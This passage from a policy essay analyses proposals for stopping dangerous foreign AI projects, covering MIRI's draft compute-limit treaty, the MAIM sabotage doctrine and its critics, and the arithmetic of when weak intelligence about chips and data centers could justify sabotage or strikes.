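#### MIRI's draft agreement

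Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have since written a detailed draft, which they presented at a 2026 conference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the number of calculations used to train an AI.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
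| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

To enforce these limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first. Governments would combine the inspectors' reports with supply records, power consumption, tips from whistleblowers and their own intelligence, and could demand inspections of suspicious sites.

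The agreement would also prohibit some research, because better methods let people train an equally capable AI with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the number of calculations needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an AI that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need fewer than 10²² in five years, few enough that nobody would have to approve its training. To enforce the research ban, governments would interview the relevant scientists, who Scher and colleagues estimate number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

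The response to a violation would start with diplomacy and sanctions. Countries could then escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt or slow the work. This wording is vaguer than Yudkowsky's and does not specify what evidence would justify force.

Counting chips and calculations avoids most of the guesswork about intent, but a violation is not necessarily a threat. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so a state that secretly repeated that training run would use four times the limit without creating anything new. As with Iraq's incomplete declarations, proof that a state broke the rules may be weak evidence that it is about to do something catastrophic. Such proof might justify sanctions or an inspection, but an airstrike would require evidence of the catastrophic threat.

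Scher and colleagues defend such strict rules by arguing that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Whether that danger justifies bombing a data center also depends on the attack's chance of success and the risk of nuclear war. If a superintelligence would carry a 10 percent risk of extinction, the expected loss is about 800 million lives, counting only people alive now. If an attack on a suspected project has a 1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people, the expected death toll from war is 10 million. The threshold for attacking is the lowest probability that the suspicion is correct at which the attack would save more lives than it takes. It is about 1 percent if the attack is certain to prevent superintelligence, and 13 percent if it has a one-in-ten chance. If the risk of nuclear war is 10 percent and the chance of success is one in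 ten, the threshold is above 100 percent, and no evidence could justify the attack.

A treaty could reduce the need to decide whether to act on weak evidence by getting states to accept limits in advance. It would help least with a state that never joined, the case for which Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes. For such states, Scher and colleagues would begin with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. They acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and propose starting with smaller steps such as transparency measures.

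### Restraint and resilience

Rehman and colleagues called MAIM's threats unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defense with aggression, because the coercive act is the attempt to dominate everyone. Their reply is persuasive if the rival is seeking dominance, but if it isn't, the sabotage is a response to a false alarm and the victim can reasonably call it aggression.

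Rehman and colleagues also feared that the two sides would watch each other with near paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would cause this, with or without MAIM. MAIM did not create the fear, but a government that announces it will sabotage projects it considers dangerous gives its rivals another reason for fear. The announcement reduces the risk of war only if those rivals understand what they must avoid.

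Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also keep watching the other's progress, avoid falling far behind, and make its data centers and society better able to withstand attacks and accidents.

Mazarr argues that the Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on both sides being able to strike first. Better protection of an AI project raises a rival's threshold for attacking it, because a strike is less likely to succeed.

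Mazarr's proposal depends on AI improving gradually and unevenly, so that no state suddenly gains a decisive advantage. He concedes that leaders might be tempted to attack if a single sharp threshold appeared, and Hendrycks and Khoja think recursion could create one. The promise not to attack would be weakest in that situation, and Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

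The newest version of the RAND approach, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), relies less on trust. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military forces. The goal is for the country to get through the arrival of advanced AI, however that happens, without a disaster and with as many options left as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

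Such countermeasures would reduce what the United States stands to lose if a rival gets ahead, giving it less reason to attack on weak evidence. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that investing in resilience also makes commercial sense, because a country's long-run gain from AI is the benefit minus the cost of accidents, misuse and disruption.

Resilience protects better against a rival's military lead than against a superintelligence that nobody controls. If such an AI could overwhelm any defense, a government would still need a way to stop foreign projects from building it, even those whose owners meant no harm.

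## What the evidence about AI projects can support

A government that wants to stop a dangerous foreign AI project has to recognize it first. Satellites can find a large data center about as easily as a reactor, but a data center is weaker evidence of a dangerous project because almost every data center has a peaceful use. The CIA's director could think of no peaceful use for the reactor in the Syrian desert.

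### What outsiders can see

Chips, data centers and the computing power they supply are the easiest parts of an AI project to observe. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for states to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance, relies on these signs too heavily. He would also track energy, talented researchers, and advances in algorithms and model design. None of these signs is conclusive.

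| Sign | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The most calculations a country could do | Whether the chips serve customers, train an AI or sit in a warehouse |
| Data centers | Where the chips are, from the size of the buildings and the heat they give off | Which programs run inside |
| Power use | How busy the chips are | What they are busy with |
| Hiring | Which problems a company is working on | Whether it has solved them |
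| Published research and released models | The least that a company can do | What it is holding back |

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubts that visible signals alone will show whether a country is using its computing power for civilian or military purposes. A country may also run a data center on another country's territory.

Arnold gives an example of a false alarm. The United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when China is really preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service. Washington starts the sabotage it has planned, and China may retaliate.

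Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a rival is bidding for dominance. A state doing so would stockpile chips 90 percent of the time, and any other state 60 percent of the time, because its companies want chips anyway. Seeing a stockpile therefore raises the probability of a bid only from 20 percent to 27 percent. New data centers and rising power use would then add very little, because chips need buildings and electricity whatever they are for. An analyst who counted these as two more pieces of evidence, each as strong as the first, would wrongly arrive at 46 percent.

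Governments can also miss real progress. DeepSeek developed its R1 model with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models required, which it attributed partly to better algorithms. Officials could not have foreseen this by counting Chinese chips, and Arnold cites a report that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

Better algorithms also produce nothing that a satellite could photograph. In Arnold's example of a miss, American spies overlook a powerful new design for AI models, and China reaches superintelligence first as a result.

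Brundage suggests that governments account for how large data centers use their capacity, so that little "dark compute" remains unexplained. This is possible in principle because a chip can do only so many calculations a second. But even a small unexplained share may be enough for a large training run. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 95 percent of them. If each of the other 50,000 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, they can repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in a little over two days, or do a training run a hundred times as large in about eight months. If the number of calculations needed falls by two-thirds a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a year later the same chips could train an AI as capable as the one from the larger run in less than three months.

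Chip counts are still useful for judging how much AI a state can run. Brundage expects other states to be limited mainly by how much computing power they have for adapting and running AI. A country might train one model unnoticed, but it would have more trouble hiding a huge number of AI systems doing research day and night. Limits on chips may therefore restrain automated research, even if chip counts reveal little about a rival's newest model.

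An American president would probably have to decide on weaker evidence about Chinese AI projects than a Chinese president would have about American ones. Arnold notes that at least a dozen American laboratories develop leading models and that their security is lax, while Chinese firms have close ties to a state that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. China publishes many of its models, which helps American analysts, but either side could spread false information to make its progress look slower.

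### When automated research begins

Supporters of MAIM want fully autonomous AI research to be the main red line. Suppose a foreign intelligence agency learns the following about two imaginary companies.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | 95% | 70% |
| Share of research projects that AI leads, under human supervision | 20% | 60% |
| Effect on the pace of research | None that the company can measure | Twice as fast |

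If the red line is AI writing 90 percent of the code, only company A has crossed it. If it is AI leading half of the projects, only company B has crossed it. Neither company has crossed it if the line is AI doing research without people.

The figures also depend on how each company counts. If an AI plans an experiment and a person approves it, one company might count the work as led by the AI and the other as led by the person.

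The answer can also change faster than intelligence agencies usually work. Arnold expects progress to come in rapid spurts, so even an accurate report could soon be badly out of date.

David Abecassis of MIRI explains why AI companies themselves may not know when they are crossing the line into autonomous AI research. An AI that programs better usually also does AI research better, so a company can approach recursion without aiming at it. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a specific task, such as finding flaws in software. They can also make a finished model more capable with further training or new tools. The speed-up that AI gives human researchers grows smoothly, so there may be no particular day on which autonomous research begins.

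Abecassis therefore prefers earlier red lines, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in data centers. Inspectors could monitor these limits much more easily, but they would delay some of the benefits of AI. Violating an early red line is also weaker evidence of danger, because most people who want a large data center are not building a superintelligence. Such a line works best as a rule that states have agreed on, with penalties short of an attack.

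### Stakes with no limit

The threshold p* = C/(sL) falls as the feared loss L grows, so weak evidence can justify an attack if the feared loss is large enough. In the earlier example of a physical attack on data centers, the attack costs 480, has a 60 percent chance of success and would prevent a loss of 1,000, so the threshold is 80 percent. If the loss is 80,000, the threshold is 1 percent. If the loss has no limit, the threshold is practically zero and any suspicion justifies the attack. Officials would then act as they would under the one percent doctrine, without having to treat the suspicion as a certainty.

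Fearon calls this kind of reasoning "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. Fearon writes that if people may assume AGI has any power that physics allows, there are infinitely many terrible threats and no protection from them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all AGI research everywhere at once. Racing to build AGI would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

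He proposes three limits on what AI could do. No AI could predict a general's plan of attack if the general chose it by tossing a coin in private. Nor could it forecast the outcome of something as complex as a war. A brilliant design for a swarm of drones would still need factories, training and thousands of small decisions before it was useful in battle. These limits reduce L and give other countries more time to respond. The third limit is the least secure, because AI might also learn to run the factories.

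People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone will not accept a low L. But they still have to consider what an attack could start. Suppose it has a chance e of causing a war about as bad as the harm the attacker fears, and let C₀ be all its other costs. The threshold is then

p* = (C₀ + eL)/(sL) = e/s + C₀/(sL).

As L grows, the last term shrinks toward zero, so the threshold stays near e/s even when the stakes are very high. If e is 5 percent and s is 25 percent, e/s is 20 percent. With C₀ at 20, the threshold is then 28 percent when L is 1,000 and almost exactly 20 percent when L is a million.

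The next table gives e/s for other values.

| Chance that the attack starts such a war (e) | Success 25% | Success 50% | Success 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| 10% | 40% | 20% | 11% |
| 25% | 100% | 50% | 28% |

This is illustrative arithmetic, since nobody has measured e or s. It also rests on several assumptions:

- **The war is about as bad as the harm it is meant to prevent.** If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons will still protect a country that loses the AI race, a nuclear war would be worse than losing. If it is twice as bad, the threshold rises from 20 to 40 percent. For somebody who compares a war that kills a billion people with the extinction of all eight billion, it falls to 2.5 percent.
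- **The risk of war is the same whether or not the suspicion is correct.** If it is 10 percent when the rival really is bidding for dominance and 5 percent when it is not, the threshold is 25 percent.
- **The two losses add up.** If either one would destroy everything, so that nobody can suffer both, the threshold is about 17 percent.
- **Holding back does not itself carry a risk of war**, apart from any war that the rival's success would cause, which L already includes.

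An attacker usually cannot raise the chance of success, s, without also raising the chance of starting a war, e. Mueller writes that crippling the large American AI industry with physical attacks would take more than a few low-casualty strikes. Quiet sabotage might have a 1 percent chance of starting a war and a 10 percent chance of success, which gives a threshold of 10 percent. A bombing campaign with a 25 percent chance of starting a war and a 60 percent chance of success would have a threshold of 42 percent.

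Mueller also points out that an attack that requires few resources can be tempting even if it will probably fail. He advises governments not to secretly attack a serious adversary unless they are confident the attack is worthwhile and are ready for the consequences if someone exposes it. C may be low only because officials have left those consequences out.

Covert sabotage in the earlier example has an expected loss of 20 and a 20 percent chance of preventing a loss of 1,000, so its threshold is 10 percent. That figure of 20 assumes no more than a 2 percent chance of a war as bad as the feared harm. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss is at least 50 and the threshold at least 25 percent. The stockpile of chips raised the probability of a bid to 27 percent, which would then barely justify sabotage even if the only alternative were doing nothing. Asking China what the chips are for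 and watching where they go would have a far smaller expected loss.

### Sabotage that only delays

These examples count an attack as a success only if it prevents the harm, and Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than postpone it. Developers monitor model training closely and can restart from a saved version if someone interferes. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have. A company may also use several kinds of chips belonging to different operators, so a single attack is unlikely to reach them all. In the war games he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but he had not yet seen either side halt the other's work.

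If sabotage can only delay a project, s is the chance that it causes a delay multiplied by the chance that the delay makes a lasting difference. Suppose sabotage has a 60 percent chance of delaying a project by six months, and a 25 percent chance that six months is long enough for the attacker to catch up or for the two sides to agree on limits. Then s is 15 percent. With a 5 percent risk of war, the threshold is 33 percent, compared with 8 percent if the sabotage had the same 60 percent chance of stopping the project permanently.

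If two sides sabotage each other and each loses six months, neither gains on the other. The delay could still reduce the danger of losing control of an AI, but only if somebody used the time to make AI safer.

### How much time is left

A government will accept weaker evidence if it thinks it will soon lose the chance to act, and experts disagree widely about when that might happen. In one volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Kreps assumed it was 15 to 30 years away.

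Suppose sabotage costs 50 and has a 20 percent chance of preventing a loss of 1,000, and a few more months of intelligence work would settle what a suspicious project is for. An official who sees a 5 percent chance that sabotage will be too late by then should act now only if the probability that the project is a bid for dominance is above 87 percent. For an official who sees a 60 percent chance, the threshold is 36 percent. The two may agree about all the intelligence and have different thresholds only because they disagree about the pace of AI research.

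*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which RAND had participants advise the US government on a sudden AI breakthrough. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to get it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. But those procedures give a dissenting agency, like the State Department's intelligence bureau in 2002, a chance to object before the government acts.

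### How the suspected state would respond

The probability of a bid for dominance also depends on how the rival expects others to behave. In the Debs-Monteiro model, a government that sees no proof sometimes attacks anyway, and the target takes this into account when deciding whether to arm. The next table compares the earlier example, in which the target gains 0.5 from a successful weapon, with one in which it gains 0.9, as it might from a dominant AI. Attacking still subtracts 0.1 from the government's payoff, and arming still subtracts 0.05 from the target's.

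| Chance of detection | Gain of 0.5: disputes that end in attack | Gain of 0.5: share of attacks that are mistaken | Gain of 0.9: disputes that end in attack | Gain of 0.9: share of attacks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 87% | 73% | 92% | 85% |
| 60% | 81% | 57% | 88% | 74% |
| 90% | 0% | – | 72% | 27% |
| 95% | 0% | – | 0% | – |

Higher stakes make attacks more common and more often mistaken, and peace then requires better detection. AI may be an especially bad case because secret research could cost its owner little. A data center can switch to other work and, unlike a secret uranium plant, earns money from customers. When the gain is 0.9, lowering the extra cost of arming from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the detection rate needed for peace from 94 to 99 percent.

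The model exaggerates how often nuclear powers would attack each other because it sets the loss from an attack at only 0.1. It is more relevant to sabotage that is deniable and carries little loss, where false alarms could become routine.

Inspections would raise the chance of detection, but the two sides first have to agree to them. Abecassis calls it circular to expect threats of sabotage to produce that agreement, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see, and it could see the activity only if inspections had already begun. The state could threaten something else, such as unrelated data centers, but he calls that blackmail and writes that any resulting openness would need the utmost scrutiny before anyone trusted it.

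Secrecy is another obstacle, which is why Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. States could accept nuclear inspectors because a visit to a power plant reveals little about a country's armed forces. Inspectors checking an advanced AI might need to see its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it. Arnold similarly worries that a spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it.

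Vaynman and Volpe think the signs can be made less ambiguous. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they kept the missiles in hardened underground silos and the space rockets above ground, so an observer could tell them apart. Governments could do something similar by allowing highly automated AI research only at declared sites. If every honest company complied, an undeclared site would be much stronger evidence than a stockpile of chips.

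Kreps would rely on more modest openness, such as published test results and figures for computing use. She argues that the long, ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, so faster and more visible progress could make the world safer. More visible progress should help for the same reason that better detection does, but faster progress is less certain to help because it also gives governments less time to check an alarming report.

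### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which AGI might lead to preventive war in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded that the probability of such a war is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

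Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their four main variables, which fit the threshold formula well.

| Variable | Place in the formula |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in the balance of power | L |
| How well preventive strategies work | s |
| What those strategies cost | C |
| How inevitable conflict with the rival seems | L, because it affects how likely the rival is to use its new power |

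None of the four is p, the probability that the rival has such a project, so a government would still have to estimate p separately.

The finding about monopolies complicates the case for MAIM, which is mainly about a trailing state sabotaging the leader. The leading country may be the more likely attacker, because it would probably have better tools for sabotage and would know from its own work what AGI can do. A country that is behind may not want to attack at all. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use.

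Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the country that builds it first to keep its lead. A president who came to believe this would have a lower threshold for attacking even if nothing had changed in the rival's laboratories. Clark says this puts people who advise governments in a dilemma, because keeping leaders uninformed about powerful AI seems crazy, but informing them could make war more likely.

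Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell what AGI could do, though he admits that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to do the opposite. Advisers can be honest with leaders about the stakes (L) and still reduce the danger if they also explain how likely an attack is to fail or to start a war (e and s).

### Whether the race itself is to blame

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they attribute this to the AI race rather than to MAIM. They gave the same answer to critics who feared a hair-trigger balance. They write that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate. They think a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

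RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives this reply some support. It models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever its opponent does. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but both sides choose sabotage, and neither needs a doctrine to start. Possible superweapons and preemptive strikes make the situation even less stable. But the choice of sabotage depends on the model's assumed payoffs. Real leaders may fear war more than these players do, as the low probability in Burdette and Demelash's conclusion suggests.

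If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, the threshold for sabotage is lower than e/s, because a government should count only the risk of war that its attack adds. Suppose the race has a 3 percent chance of causing such a war even if nobody attacks, and sabotage raises this to 5 percent. The added risk is 2 percentage points, so with a 25 percent chance of success the threshold is 8 percent instead of 20 percent. If sabotage instead raises the risk to 8 percent, the threshold is 20 percent again. The danger of the race therefore supports sabotage only if sabotage adds little to that danger.

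The reply is less convincing about false alarms. Arnold's cloud-computing disaster requires the United States to misread the stockpile and be prepared to act on that reading. The race may make the misreading unavoidable, but the United States can choose whether to be prepared to act on it. A government that watched its rivals and protected its own data centers, but did not sabotage anyone, would sometimes misread a stockpile too. It would then waste money on the wrong precautions, but China would have no attack to respond to.

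Hendrycks and Khoja would say that governments will not hold back for long, so it is better to give them clear steps and a reason to accept inspections. Inspections would reduce both misses and false alarms, whether or not a threat backed them. But until rivals admit inspectors, a government that follows MAIM would choose its targets on the evidence available now.
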